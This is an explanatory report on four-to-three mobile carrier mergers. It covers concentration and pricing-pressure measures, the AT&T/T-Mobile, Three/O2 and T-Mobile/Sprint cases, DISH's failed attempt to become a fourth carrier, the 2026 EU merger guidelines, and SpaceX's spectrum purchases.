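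Carriers also sell wholesale access to virtual operators, and authorities treat this as a second market. In the retail market, an authority can count a virtual operator's customers separately or add them to the host carrier's. If the carriers' shares in the example include virtual operators' customers, the merger raises the HHI from 2,750 to 3,350. If a fifth of each carrier's customers buy from virtual operators, and ten such operators each have 2 per cent of the market, counting them separately cuts the carriers' shares to 28, 24, 16 and 12 per cent. The merger then raises the HHI only from 1,800 to 2,184.

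That difference can affect who bears the burden of proof. Under the 2010 American merger guidelines, regulators presumed harm if a merger raised the HHI by more than 200 points to above 2,500. This merger would have triggered that presumption by the first count but not the second. The 2023 guidelines lowered the thresholds to 100 and 1,800, and the merger exceeds both by either count.

The HHI is useful for identifying mergers that need a close look, but it is a poor guide to how much prices would rise. Scaled in proportion, the estimates of Genakos and colleagues associate a 600-point increase with bills about 6 per cent higher in their European data and 12 per cent higher in their full sample. But those are averages from before 2015, and the index cannot show whether the two merging carriers were competing for the same customers.

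### How closely the merging carriers compete

When a carrier raises its price, some customers leave and it loses the margin on each of them. After a merger, some of those customers switch to the company's other brand, so the loss is smaller and a price rise becomes more attractive. The diversion ratio is the share of departing customers who would go to the merger partner.

Say the ratio is 25 per cent. If 100 customers leave one brand, 25 go to the other and bring in a margin of €10 each. The merged company recovers €250, or €2.50 for every customer who left. The gross upward pricing pressure index (GUPPI) expresses that amount as a share of the price:

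GUPPI = diversion ratio × partner's margin × (partner's price ÷ own price) = 0.25 × 0.50 × 1 = 12.5%

A diversion ratio of 25 per cent is slightly higher than it would be if departing customers chose among the other carriers in proportion to market share. In that case, 19 per cent of those leaving the larger partner would go to the smaller one (15 out of 80), and 24 per cent would go the other way (20 out of 85). Authorities can estimate diversion from surveys or from records of customers who kept their number when they switched. Those customers switched for all sorts of reasons, and customers leaving because of a price rise might choose different carriers.

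The 12.5 per cent index measures the merged company's incentive to raise prices and is not a forecast of the increase. The company would behave as if each customer had become €2.50 more expensive to serve. How much of that it would pass on depends on how quickly customers leave as prices rise. If demand follows a straight line, the two brands' prices would rise by 8.3 per cent. If each 1 per cent price rise always drives away the same percentage of customers, they would rise by 50 per cent. Both calculations use the same margin and diversion ratio, hold the other carriers' prices fixed and assume no cost savings. A 50 per cent rise is hard to believe for mobile service, but data on small price changes rarely show which demand curve is closer to the truth.

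Any merger between competitors has a GUPPI above zero, so authorities have to decide what counts as small. In 2010 Carl Shapiro, then the chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division, treated values below about 5 per cent as small. An authority with enough data can also simulate the merger with a full model of demand and pricing, as Elliott and colleagues did for France. The *Appendices and glossary* to the report on Vodafone and Three by the CMA, the British competition authority, include both a simulation and a GUPPI calculation.

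### The risk of coordination

The GUPPI assumes that each carrier sets its prices independently. A merger can also help the remaining carriers keep prices high together without an explicit agreement.

If four equal carriers hold back from competing, each earns a quarter of the profits. One that undercuts the others can take nearly all the profits until they respond, so a month of cheating earns about as much as four months of cooperation, or three months if there are only three carriers. In the simplest model, where cheating leads to a permanent price war, four carriers can sustain high prices if they value next month's profit at 75 per cent or more of this month's. For three carriers, the threshold is 67 per cent. Real companies value next month's profit at well above 75 per cent of this month's, so in this model either three or four carriers could coordinate.

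Authorities therefore look at whether market conditions would let the remaining carriers coordinate. In 2002 the EU's General Court held that coordination requires companies to be able to see when one of them deviates, to be able to punish it, and to be safe from outsiders who could undercut them all. Carriers can easily see deviations in published tariffs, but not in private discounts for business customers. A strong virtual operator could undercut the carriers, though it depends on one of them for its network.

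In the example, the merger would leave shares of 35, 35 and 30 per cent. Carriers of similar size tend to agree more easily on a price. Before the merger, the carrier with 15 per cent had a reason to cut its price, because it had many customers to win and few existing ones who would pay less. The merger would largely remove that incentive. The French carriers' apparent restraint over cheap brands before Free arrived suggests that the risk of coordination is real. But coordination is difficult to prove in advance, and authorities have mostly built their mobile cases on the loss of competition between the merging companies.

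### Claimed benefits and the alternative to the merger

Cost savings can cancel the incentive to raise prices if they reduce the cost of serving an additional customer. In the example, that cost would have to fall by a third, from €10 to €6.67. A saving of €2.50 would not quite be enough, because it would also increase the margin on customers who switch between the two brands.

Merging carriers often promise large savings from closing duplicate masts and offices. Most of these savings are in fixed costs, so they raise profits but give the company no direct reason to charge less. Pooling two networks' spectrum is more relevant, because it makes extra traffic cheaper to carry or gives customers faster service. US and European authorities ask whether they can verify a claimed benefit, whether customers would share in it, and whether the companies could get it without merging. Carriers that could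 share masts by contract will have trouble showing that savings on masts require a merger.

Reviewers should compare what would happen with the merger to what would happen without it. If the smallest carrier is about to close, its customers and spectrum will go elsewhere anyway, and the merger may do no additional harm. Companies that make this argument generally have to show that the carrier would soon fail, that no other buyer would do less harm, and that its assets would otherwise leave the market. The merger is harder to judge when the carrier is weak and would survive but invest very little. The carrier's owner knows the most about its prospects and, after agreeing to sell, has a strong reason to describe them as poor.

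### AT&T's bid for T-Mobile

In the United States, the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". To block a merger, the Justice Department has to persuade a federal judge. It usually begins by showing a large increase in concentration, which creates a presumption of harm. The companies then try to rebut the presumption. If they succeed, the department must produce more evidence, and it bears the burden of persuading the judge throughout. The FCC separately reviews the transfer of licences, and there the companies have the burden of proof.

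AT&T, the second-largest American carrier, agreed in March 2011 to buy T-Mobile USA, the fourth-largest, from Deutsche Telekom for $39 billion. The Justice Department sued that August. It said the deal would raise the national HHI by nearly 700 points to more than 3,100, close to the figures in the worked example. It alleged harm nationally and in 97 of the 100 largest local markets. It also argued that T-Mobile put more pressure on prices than would be expected of a carrier its size.

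AT&T's main claim was that it needed T-Mobile's spectrum and masts to bring 4G to 97 per cent of Americans instead of 80 per cent. Then one of its lawyers accidentally filed a letter on the FCC's public website that put the cost of the additional coverage at about $3.8 billion, a tenth of what AT&T was paying for T-Mobile. This suggested that AT&T could afford the expansion without the merger. In November 2012, a year after the deal collapsed, AT&T announced that it would extend 4G to 300 million people by the end of 2014, nearly the coverage it had promised.

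In November 2011 the FCC's chairman proposed sending the merger to a formal hearing, and AT&T withdrew its application. FCC staff then published a report that rejected most of the claimed benefits. AT&T abandoned the deal on 19 December, before any court had ruled on it. Under the purchase agreement, AT&T had to give Deutsche Telekom $3 billion in cash, plus spectrum and a roaming agreement.

T-Mobile did not look like a strong competitor at the time. It lost about two million contract customers in 2012, and it had no 4G network of the kind its rivals were building. It used the spectrum from AT&T to help build such a network. In 2013 it combined with MetroPCS and, in March, stopped selling two-year service contracts. It then offered early phone upgrades, free data abroad and payments to cover the penalties that customers owed for leaving other carriers. It gained two million contract customers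 in 2013 and nearly five million in 2014. Its total customers rose from 33 million at the end of 2012 to 63 million three years later, with MetroPCS accounting for about nine million of the increase.

The larger carriers, AT&T and Verizon, responded with their own early-upgrade plans within months, and both had dropped two-year phone contracts for consumers by early 2016. In February 2017 Verizon brought back unlimited data, which T-Mobile had been using to win customers. By official figures, mobile service prices were 13 per cent lower that April than a year before, partly because the statisticians counted the bigger data allowances as a price cut.

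This is the best single case for blocking a four-to-three merger, because customers benefited from both T-Mobile's own offers and its rivals' reactions. It also shows that a falling market share can be a poor guide to a carrier's future. But the failed deal also gave T-Mobile billions of dollars' worth of cash and spectrum from a competitor. Without a similar payment, another blocked merger might leave a weak carrier just as weak. In 2020, a federal judge allowed T-Mobile to buy Sprint.

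### Three and O2 in Britain

The European Commission can prohibit a merger without going to court first, and the companies can then appeal. Until 2004, it had to show that the merger would create or strengthen a dominant position, meaning roughly that one company, or a group acting together, could ignore competitors. This left a gap, because a merger between two smaller carriers could reduce competition without making anyone dominant. Under the current Merger Regulation, the Commission has to show that a merger would significantly impede effective competition, which can happen even if the merger doesn't create or strengthen a dominant position.

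The most important test of this rule began in 2015, when Hutchison, Three's owner, asked to buy O2, the British business of the Spanish company Telefónica. According to the General Court of the European Union's *CK Telecoms UK Investments v Commission* (2020), EE had between 30 and 40 per cent of subscribers, O2 had between 20 and 30 per cent, and Vodafone and Three each had between 10 and 20 per cent. The merged company would have been the largest carrier, though with well under half of the market. Britain's competition authority asked to take over the review, but the Commission refused because it wanted a consistent approach to mobile mergers across Europe.

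On 11 May 2016 the Commission prohibited the purchase, after concluding that it would do harm in three ways:

- Customers would have less choice and probably pay more, because Three and O2 would stop competing with each other and the other carriers would face less pressure.
- Networks would improve more slowly. Three shared a network with EE, and O2 shared one with Vodafone, so the merged company would have been a partner in both arrangements.
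- Virtual operators would have fewer carriers to buy wholesale access from.

The law firm Fieldfisher's *European Commission blocks Three/O2 UK mobile merger* describes the second concern as a risk that the deal was really a four-to-one merger at the network level. The merged company would have known both competitors' network plans, and it could have weakened either competitor by neglecting the network it shared with that competitor. The European Commission's *Opinion of the Advisory Committee on Restrictive Agreements and Dominant Position* (2016) records that representatives of the EU's national competition authorities agreed with all three concerns and considered the proposed remedies inadequate. The Commission had approved the same buyer's purchase of O2's Irish business in 2014, subject to conditions.

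Hutchison also failed to persuade the Commission that the merger would bring benefits. The Commission could not verify the efficiencies Hutchison claimed, and found that they did not depend on the merger and were unlikely to benefit customers. Pinsent Masons reported that Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said there was no "compelling evidence" that consolidation was necessary for investment in new networks.

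Hutchison appealed, and in May 2020 the General Court annulled the prohibition. It held that the Commission had to show a "strong probability" of harm. Herbert Smith Freehills' *General Court landmark ruling in Three/O2 Commission prohibition* places this standard between the balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court also wanted evidence that Three and O2 were particularly close competitors and that Three was unusually aggressive on price. It said the Commission's price analysis should have included the "standard" efficiencies that supposedly come with every merger.

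The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that judgment on 13 July 2023. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court must rule once more on the lawfulness* (2023) sets out its main conclusions:

| Issue | General Court, 2020 | Court of Justice, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | Strong probability of harm | Harm more likely than not |
| Closeness of competition | The companies must be particularly close competitors | Close competitors are enough |
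| "Important competitive force" | The company must compete particularly aggressively on price and influence rivals' pricing | It must matter more than its market share suggests |
| Efficiencies | The Commission should assume standard ones | The companies must prove any they claim |

LexBlog traces the "more likely than not" standard to an earlier case about the merger of Bertelsmann's and Sony's music businesses. The standard applies to approvals as well as prohibitions, according to *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023), a commentary by the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo on Chillin'Competition. The Commission therefore has to decide which outcome is more likely, and can't approve a merger merely because the evidence of harm is inconclusive.

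The standard depends more on how likely a merger is to cause significant harm than on how large that harm would be. A merger with a 40 per cent chance of raising prices by 20 per cent, and otherwise no effect, would probably pass, while one certain to raise them by 8 per cent would probably fail, even though the expected increase is 8 per cent in both cases.

Ibáñez Colomo points out that the court did not say when an impediment to competition becomes "significant" if no company is dominant. It rejected the General Court's stricter test and said that losing an important competitive constraint between the merging companies could be enough. But it accepted that not all carriers in a four-carrier market compete closely with each other, so the Commission still has to examine each merger.

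The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court without deciding whether the prohibition was lawful. By then this made little practical difference, because the companies had long since abandoned the merger, as Mobile World Live noted. O2 had combined with the cable company Virgin Media in 2021. Three remained independent until 2025 but never had a revival like T-Mobile's.

### The EU guidelines of December 2026

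On 7 December 2026 the Commission adopted new merger guidelines, replacing those of 2004 and 2008. They apply to mergers notified from the start of 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026) calls this the biggest change to EU merger rules in about 20 years. The legal test stays the same because it comes from the Merger Regulation.

The guidelines give more detail than the old ones on when a merger that increases scale can help competition. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), they explain how to distinguish such mergers from those that create harmful market power. Carriers will cite this in support of four-to-three mergers. But Latham & Watkins' *New draft EU merger guidelines*, a law firm's analysis of the Commission's April draft, expected deals such as cross-border combinations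 to benefit most clearly, and only where competition would remain robust. A cross-border purchase, unlike a four-to-three merger, leaves each country with as many carriers as before.

Under the guidelines, officials should also consider how a merger would affect investment and innovation, which could count for or against it. The April draft included the loss of competition to invest among the possible harms and mentioned telecoms in connection with it, according to Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* (2026). The Commission had made much the same argument against Three and O2 in 2016.

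The treatment of efficiencies may matter most for carriers. Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission publishes draft revised merger guidelines* explains that the draft separated direct efficiencies, such as lower costs, from dynamic ones, which improve a company's ability or incentive to invest and innovate. The final guidelines accept that dynamic benefits may take longer to appear. In the worked example, a price rise of 8.3 per cent costs a customer €20 a year. Suppose the merged network is worth an extra €30 a year to that customer from the fourth year. The customer is €40 worse off over five years but €10 better off over ten. Discounting future amounts by 5 per cent a year turns the ten-year gain into a small loss. The Commission could therefore reach a different decision by looking further ahead, but the later benefits are also the hardest to verify.

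Companies will still have to prove the benefits they claim. White & Case's *The European Commission's new draft Merger Guidelines* (2026) found that the April draft kept market shares and the HHI, as well as the existing conditions for efficiency claims. Those conditions have been very hard to meet. As of November 2026, the Commission had never formally cleared a merger solely because of its efficiencies, according to the economic consultancy Analysis Group (2026).

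The carriers had wanted a clearer change. In their response to the draft, the trade associations Connect Europe and GSMA (2026) noted that wireless investment per person was 2.5 times as high in the United States as in the EU in 2024. That comparison doesn't show that mergers would close the gap, since Americans are more spread out and have tended to pay more for service. The law firm Freshfields (2026) asked for specific guidance on telecoms, which it said the draft lacked. Barbini and Renié (2026), writing for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argue instead in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised companies' markups over cost.

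Connect Europe's *New EU Merger Guidelines must turn Europe's competitiveness ambitions into economic reality* (2026) welcomed the final guidelines but said "the real test starts now." The courts may limit how far the Commission can go, because the CK Telecoms judgment confirmed that the Commission's guidelines do not bind them. The guidelines don't govern reviews by national authorities, so the proposed break-up of SFR, now before the French competition authority, will not show how the Commission intends to use them.

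## Replacing a lost carrier: T-Mobile, Sprint and DISH

In 2020 the United States allowed T-Mobile, which AT&T had failed to buy nine years earlier, to take over Sprint. The merger reduced the number of national carriers from four to three, and it was allowed on the condition that the companies help set up a new fourth carrier. The satellite-television company DISH bought most of Sprint's prepaid business and promised to build a national network. DISH met its main construction deadlines but attracted few customers to the network. By the middle of 2026 its parent company, EchoStar, had given up the network and was selling much of the spectrum.

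### The merger and the settlement

T-Mobile and Sprint, the third- and fourth-largest American carriers, agreed to merge in April 2018 in an all-share deal valuing Sprint at about $26 billion. Sprint's owner, the Japanese company SoftBank, had dropped an earlier merger plan in 2014 after officials made clear that they would oppose it. The two carriers had complementary spectrum. T-Mobile had recently bought licences at 600 MHz, where signals travel far into the countryside, and Sprint had more spectrum at 2.5 GHz than it could afford to use. The companies argued that together they could build a much faster 5G network than either could alone.

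The Justice Department sued to stop the merger on 26 July 2019 and filed a proposed settlement the same day. In its complaint, the department predicted that the merger would cost customers billions of dollars a year and make it easier for the three remaining carriers to coordinate. Sprint and T-Mobile competed especially hard for prepaid customers, who pay in advance and tend to have less money, and for virtual operators looking for a network to use. The department thought that, without further conditions, the merger's efficiencies were unlikely to outweigh the harm, particularly in the short term.

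Some of those conditions, or remedies, were structural, requiring the companies to sell assets, and others were behavioural, requiring them to promise certain conduct. Most concerned DISH, which had spent years buying spectrum but had no mobile network. DISH also made commitments to the FCC about when it would build one.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Boost Mobile and most of Sprint's other prepaid business | About 9.3 million customers, for $1.4 billion |
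| Sprint's 800 MHz licences | An option to buy up to 14 MHz across the country for about $3.6 billion, after three years |
| Network access | Seven years of wholesale service on T-Mobile's network |
| Masts and shops | A chance to take over at least 20,000 sites and hundreds of shops that the merged company no longer needed |
| First deadline | A 5G network covering 20 per cent of the population by June 2022 |
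| Second deadline | Coverage of 70 per cent by June 2023, with at least 15,000 sites |
| Penalties | Up to $2.2 billion for missing the deadlines, and the possible loss of licences |

DISH would also owe $360 million if it turned down the 800 MHz licences, unless its network already covered a fifth of the population.

The FCC approved the merger in the autumn of 2019 by three votes to two, with both Democratic commissioners dissenting. The commission's Republican chairman, Ajit Pai, had announced his support in May, before the settlement. He did so after the companies promised to cover 97 per cent of the population with 5G within three years and not to raise prices during that time.

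### Doubts about DISH

Under the Tunney Act, a court must find that an antitrust settlement is in the public interest before approving it, and anyone may comment. Seven economists, including Economides and Kwoka, objected to this settlement in *Economists' Tunney Act Comments on the DOJ's Proposed Remedy*. They accepted the Justice Department's account of the harm but argued that DISH could not repair it.

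DISH would begin as a virtual operator, a type of company that the Justice Department and the FCC had never treated as a serious constraint on carriers. It would depend for years on T-Mobile, the company it was supposed to challenge. Even if DISH met its second deadline, its network would cover only 70 per cent of the population, while Sprint's already covered more than 90 per cent. The economists were "highly skeptical" that DISH would ever build the network.

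The economists worried most about prepaid and wholesale customers, for whom Sprint was especially important. They estimated that the merger would raise the HHI for prepaid service from 2,880 to 3,688, even if DISH counted as a full competitor. T-Mobile and Sprint together had nearly 68 per cent of wholesale connections, and combining them would raise the wholesale HHI by 2,256 points. The economists called this roughly a two-to-one merger, which overstates the loss of competition because Verizon was already selling network access to the cable companies Comcast and Charter. But Verizon and AT&T had more retail customers to lose to a cheap virtual operator than T-Mobile or Sprint did, so they had less reason to offer good wholesale terms.

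Economides and colleagues also judged the settlement by the department's own standards. Makan Delrahim, the head of its antitrust division, had said the department should be sceptical of behavioural remedies. His deputy, Barry Nigro, had said the merging companies, not consumers, should bear the risk that a remedy might fail. Under this settlement, T-Mobile would keep Sprint even if DISH failed. DISH would pay the penalties for missing its deadlines, and customers would have one carrier fewer.

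### Why the states lost

Ten attorneys general, led by those of New York and California, had sued to block the merger in June 2019, before the settlement. Others joined the suit and some settled, leaving 13 states and the District of Columbia to go to trial that December in federal court in Manhattan. They argued that the merger would cost the two companies' customers at least $4.5 billion a year.

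Judge Victor Marrero ruled for T-Mobile and Sprint on 11 February 2020. He accepted that the increase in concentration was large enough to create a presumption of harm, but found that the companies had rebutted that presumption. The two sides' economists had reached opposite conclusions by respectable methods, so he relied heavily on the companies' past conduct and their executives' testimony.

He thought T-Mobile would continue to compete hard after the merger because it had built its business on undercutting AT&T and Verizon, and because it would want to fill the large amount of new capacity it gained. The second reason is stronger, because T-Mobile had cut prices when it was small. After the merger it would have more than a third of the country's subscribers and much more to lose from a general price cut.

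Marrero also found that Sprint could not remain a strong competitor, because it had heavy debts, a poor network and no realistic plan for fixing either. Sprint was not about to close, so the companies could not rely on the strict failing-firm test, but a court can still discount a company's market share because the company is weak. T-Mobile had also looked weak in 2011, but it received a payment when AT&T's bid collapsed, and Sprint could not expect a similar one.

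Finally, he expected DISH to become a real fourth carrier. It already held valuable spectrum, the settlement gave it customers and a network to use until it built its own, and the FCC could penalise it if it failed to build. These points answered the states' argument that DISH would prefer to hold its licences without using them. They did not settle whether a company that built a network under threat of penalties would also persuade people to use it.

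The merger closed on 1 April 2020, and a federal court approved the Justice Department's settlement the same day. DISH took over Boost that July.

### DISH as a carrier

Boost began losing customers almost immediately. The total fell from about 9.3 million at the takeover to 8.5 million at the end of 2021, 7.4 million at the end of 2023 and 7.0 million at the end of 2024. These totals include customers DISH gained by buying several smaller virtual operators, so Boost's original customers were leaving even faster.

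Some of the losses came from a dispute with T-Mobile. Most Boost customers had phones that relied on Sprint's old 3G network, and in the autumn of 2020 T-Mobile said it would shut that network down at the start of 2022. DISH complained that it had expected more time. T-Mobile replied that it had given plenty of notice and that DISH was trying to avoid the cost of new phones. In July 2021 the Justice Department wrote to both companies expressing grave concerns about the shutdown, and T-Mobile eventually delayed it by three months. By then DISH had agreed to pay AT&T at least $5 billion over ten years to use its network as well.

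DISH built a network, which the economists had doubted it would do. The network opened in Las Vegas in the spring of 2022, covered a fifth of the population that June, and passed 70 per cent by the deadline a year later. Its design was unusual, with equipment from many suppliers and much of the software running in Amazon's cloud. Few phones worked well on it at first, and as late as May 2025, fewer than one in five of DISH's customers were using it.

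Building the network also used up money that DISH needed to buy the 800 MHz licences. Its option on them fell due in the summer of 2023, when interest rates were high and its television business was shrinking. DISH paid T-Mobile $100 million for a delay but still could not raise the rest, and the option expired on 1 April 2024. DISH did not owe the $360 million, because it had built enough of a network to be exempt.

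T-Mobile still had to sell the licences, and the settlement limited who could buy them. In March 2025 T-Mobile applied to transfer them to Grain Management, an investment firm, in exchange for $2.9 billion and licences in the 600 MHz band. According to the FCC's *Applications of T-Mobile USA, Inc. and Grain Management, LLC* (2026), the spectrum had been underused for years while T-Mobile tried to sell it. The settlement had kept the licences available for a fourth carrier, but customers got little benefit from them in the meantime.

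### The FCC inquiry and the sales

DISH had merged with EchoStar at the end of 2023. Charlie Ergen, DISH's co-founder, largely owned both companies. In September 2024 the FCC extended EchoStar's remaining build-out deadlines, and in return EchoStar agreed to build faster in some places and offer customers a cheap plan.

The FCC changed course under its next chairman, Brendan Carr. In May 2025 he told EchoStar that the agency would examine whether the company had met its 5G obligations. The FCC asked for comments on the extension it had granted eight months earlier, and on how much EchoStar was using its licences around 2 GHz for satellite service. SpaceX, which wanted to use those frequencies to connect ordinary phones to its Starlink satellites, had been telling the FCC that EchoStar barely used them.

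According to the FCC, EchoStar chose not to make a $326 million interest payment at the end of May and withheld another $183 million a few days later. It made both payments within the 30-day grace period but then skipped a $114 million payment. Journalists reported that it was preparing for bankruptcy.

EchoStar solved its immediate problem by selling spectrum. It agreed in August to sell AT&T about 50 MHz for $23 billion, and in September to sell SpaceX its main licences around 2 GHz for $17 billion. Converge Digest's *SpaceX Gains 50 MHz S-band, Paving Way for Satellite-Grade 5G* (2025) reported that SpaceX would pay up to half in cash and half in its own shares, and would cover about $2 billion of interest on EchoStar's debt through 2027. A later addition brought SpaceX's purchase to 65 MHz and $19.6 billion. EchoStar said it expected the two sales to settle the FCC's inquiries, according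 to The Express Tribune.

The FCC approved both sales on 12 May 2026, although AT&T's purchase exceeded the agency's low-band threshold in much of the country. The FCC (2026) promised "new, disruptive competition" from the two sales, mainly because SpaceX could offer phone service from space.

Boost survived as a brand, but its customers now use AT&T's masts, while EchoStar keeps some of the central equipment that handles their calls and data. EchoStar calls itself a "hybrid mobile network operator", and the FCC's announcement described the arrangement as a hybrid virtual operator. Boost is now a virtual operator, roughly as it was when DISH bought it.

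The companies that had built the network did less well. In September 2025, DISH Wireless, the subsidiary that had signed the contracts, began telling thousands of landlords, tower companies and suppliers that it no longer had to honour their contracts. They filed more than 200 lawsuits. The FCC approved the sales on the condition that EchoStar put $2.4 billion into a fund for valid claims. DISH Wireless and several other EchoStar subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy on 30 June 2026.

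One claim then turned out to be large enough to use up the whole fund. DISH Wireless and its affiliates had spent more than $13 billion on the network, mostly with money borrowed from another part of the group, and $8.8 billion of that loan was outstanding. The bankruptcy papers suggested that the holders of this claim might try to collect from the fund. On 30 July the FCC ruled that they could not, because the money was for companies that had done the construction work. The episode may make a future fourth carrier more expensive to start, since tower owners and contractors now have a good reason to ask a newcomer's parent company for a guarantee.

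### Why the replacement failed

DISH was in some ways an odd choice. Free and Videotron had healthy broadband or cable businesses, while DISH had no wires into people's homes and a satellite-television business that had been losing subscribers for years. Comcast or Charter would have resembled Videotron more closely, but both could already sell mobile service over Verizon's network without building their own, and a regulator can't make a company take on a project of this size. DISH was willing to build a network and already had the spectrum for it.

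DISH's dependence on T-Mobile did some harm, but less than the economists feared. As a made-up example, suppose T-Mobile earned $10 a month from each Boost customer using its network and $25 from each customer of its own. If a departing Boost customer had a 30 per cent chance of joining T-Mobile, T-Mobile could expect to gain $7.50 a month and lose $10, so it would be better off if Boost kept the customer. But if DISH moved that customer onto its own network, T-Mobile would lose the $10 and gain nothing. T-Mobile therefore had some reason to keep Boost in business as a reseller, but very little to help it become a carrier. The 3G dispute is consistent with this, although T-Mobile also had a sound engineering reason to close an old network and reuse its spectrum. Boost kept shrinking after 2021, even though DISH could then use AT&T's network instead, so T-Mobile cannot have been the only cause.

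The official conditions measured how many people DISH's network could reach but barely covered how many used it, a weakness that few people discussed at the time. DISH therefore had a strong reason to build, because otherwise it could lose licences worth tens of billions of dollars. But once it had met the 2023 deadline, it could keep most of those licences for the time being with hardly any customers on the network.

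The licences were a decent investment. DISH had paid about $13.5 billion at auction for the spectrum it sold to AT&T for $23 billion, a return of roughly 8 per cent a year. It had acquired the licences in the original SpaceX deal for less than $5 billion, mostly from bankrupt satellite companies, and sold them with some international satellite rights for $17 billion. Before interest and tax, the two sales brought in about $22 billion more than the licences had cost, well over the $13 billion DISH had spent on the network.

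DISH may not always have meant to sell its spectrum. A company that only wanted to hold spectrum would be unlikely to spend $13 billion unless it had to, and Ergen insisted for years that he intended to compete. But unlike Free or Rakuten, DISH could do reasonably well from its spectrum even if its carrier failed. It would have had a stronger incentive to succeed if the settlement's penalties had depended on winning customers, although a carrier can also gain customers for a while by selling service at a loss.

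Debt did more immediate damage. A new carrier pays for its masts years before it earns revenue from customers, and DISH borrowed for both spectrum and construction. In late 2022 it was paying 11.75 per cent on new secured bonds, more than its spectrum was gaining in value. High borrowing costs help to explain why it let the 800 MHz option lapse, and they left it with little to spend on advertising or phones. Wealthier shareholders could have funded it for longer, as Hutchison did for Three in Britain.

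The FCC probably determined when EchoStar gave up and who got the spectrum. EchoStar had met the 2023 deadline and had an extension for the rest, but the FCC opened an inquiry that threatened its licences, which would have made it hard for any company in its position to borrow. Without the inquiry, EchoStar might have kept going for a few more years, but it would have needed a great deal of new money to become a serious competitor. Boost had shrunk for more than four years before the inquiry began. It had since started to grow again, and had about 7.5 million subscribers at the end of 2025, half a million more than a year before, but growth at that rate would have left it tiny beside T-Mobile, which had 142 million customers.

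The plan failed mainly because DISH had too little money and too few customers for the job. The government could have known much of this in 2019. It knew that DISH was new to the business and that its television income was falling, and the economists had told it that a reseller would not replace Sprint. Nobody could easily have foreseen that interest rates would rise so sharply just as the bills came in.

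### T-Mobile and UScellular

In May 2024 T-Mobile agreed to buy most of UScellular, the fifth-largest carrier, for $4.4 billion including debt. UScellular had more than four million customers, mainly in rural areas and smaller cities. T-Mobile would get those customers, the shops and about 30 per cent of the spectrum. UScellular kept its towers and arranged to sell much of its remaining spectrum to Verizon and AT&T.

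The Justice Department closed its investigation on 10 July 2025 without asking for conditions. Gail Slater, then head of the antitrust division, said in an unusually long statement that UScellular could not keep up with the cost of new technology, and that its customers would probably be better off on T-Mobile's network. The FCC approved the purchase the next day.

The rest of Slater's statement was mostly a warning about market concentration. T-Mobile, Verizon and AT&T already served more than 90 per cent of subscribers, and with the UScellular deals they would control over 80 per cent of the country's mobile spectrum. She worried that their spectrum holdings would make it harder for a fourth national carrier to emerge, and that three companies of similar size would find it easier to coordinate.

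The department had made much the same argument against AT&T's bid for T-Mobile in 2011 and in its complaint about Sprint. This time it had few grounds to block the deal. Doing so would have preserved a regional carrier that was losing customers and wanted to sell, and any buyer large enough to save money by combining networks was probably one of the big three. The main decision about a fourth national carrier had come in 2019. Less than seven weeks after Slater's warning, EchoStar agreed to sell AT&T another 50 MHz of spectrum.

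### SpaceX's plan to become a carrier

At first SpaceX offered to work with carriers. It rented space on their frequencies, including T-Mobile's, so that customers could send messages from places without masts. "We are not building a replacement for terrestrial mobile networks," its senior vice president Michael Nicolls said at the industry's 2026 congress in Barcelona (Broadband Breakfast, *SpaceX Scheduled 2027 Launch of 1,200-Satellite Mobile Constellation*).

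By August the plan had changed. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company would build a ground network with the EchoStar spectrum and expected to take "quite a few" customers from the big three. MacRumors' *SpaceX Plans Starlink Mobile Service to Compete With Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile* (2026) describes one idea for doing this without cell towers, which is to use many cheap base stations, each connected to the internet through a Starlink dish.

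On 8 October 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy from Grain the 800 MHz licences that DISH had failed to buy for $3.6 billion. Grain had received approval to acquire them only in July, and SpaceX would pay a reported $8 billion in cash (Oberoi 2026, *Starlink Mobile's latest move could spell trouble for the big three carriers*). SpaceX now described Starlink as a future "major mobile carrier", a phrase that CBS News put in its headline. Shares in AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile fell sharply, although analysts doubted that SpaceX could compete with them (Neenan 2026, *SpaceX Acquiring Grain Spectrum to Support Mobile Ambitions*).

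The purchase would give SpaceX the low-band spectrum it lacks and needs for indoor coverage, but it would add very little capacity. The 14 MHz is split into 7 MHz in each direction, so at a typical two bits a second per hertz, one antenna could send about 14 megabits a second, enough for perhaps three people watching high-definition video. Satellite capacity is also limited in cities, because each beam covers a wide area and everyone in it shares the same capacity. SpaceX's next satellites, due to start launching in 2027, should carry more than 100 times as much data as the present ones, but SpaceX would still need many base stations on the ground to serve a city well.

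Blackman (2026), in *SpaceX grabs "earthquake" 800 MHz deal as Starlink rocks US telcos*, puts the cost of a competitive national network at tens of billions of dollars. SpaceX would also need roaming while it built one, as every newcomer in the earlier comparison did. Oberoi reports that none of the big three wants to sell it wholesale access. SpaceX has no settlement like DISH's that would force them to sell. Baldock (2026), in *FCC accepts SpaceX application to acquire 800MHz spectrum*, reports that SpaceX has signed an agreement with the chipmaker Qualcomm to develop a nationwide 5G network, and that its founder, Elon Musk, has suggested it might buy an existing carrier. If it bought one of the big three, the country would still have three carriers.

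Unlike DISH, SpaceX has a profitable internet business with its own customers, can launch satellites more cheaply than anyone else, and would offer a service that works in remote places no mast reaches. But even with the Grain licences it would hold only about 79 MHz of spectrum, while AT&T holds up to 405 MHz in some areas.

Regulators did much to make SpaceX's attempt to become the fourth carrier possible, though none of them chose it for that role. The 800 MHz licences were for sale because the Justice Department had forced T-Mobile to give them up. EchoStar sold its 2 GHz spectrum under pressure from the FCC. In May the FCC let SpaceX use that spectrum from satellites, masts or both. In July it relaxed the rules on the 800 MHz band and encouraged Grain to find a satellite partner by the end of the year. Those decisions probably explain some of the difference between what Grain paid and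 what SpaceX offered.

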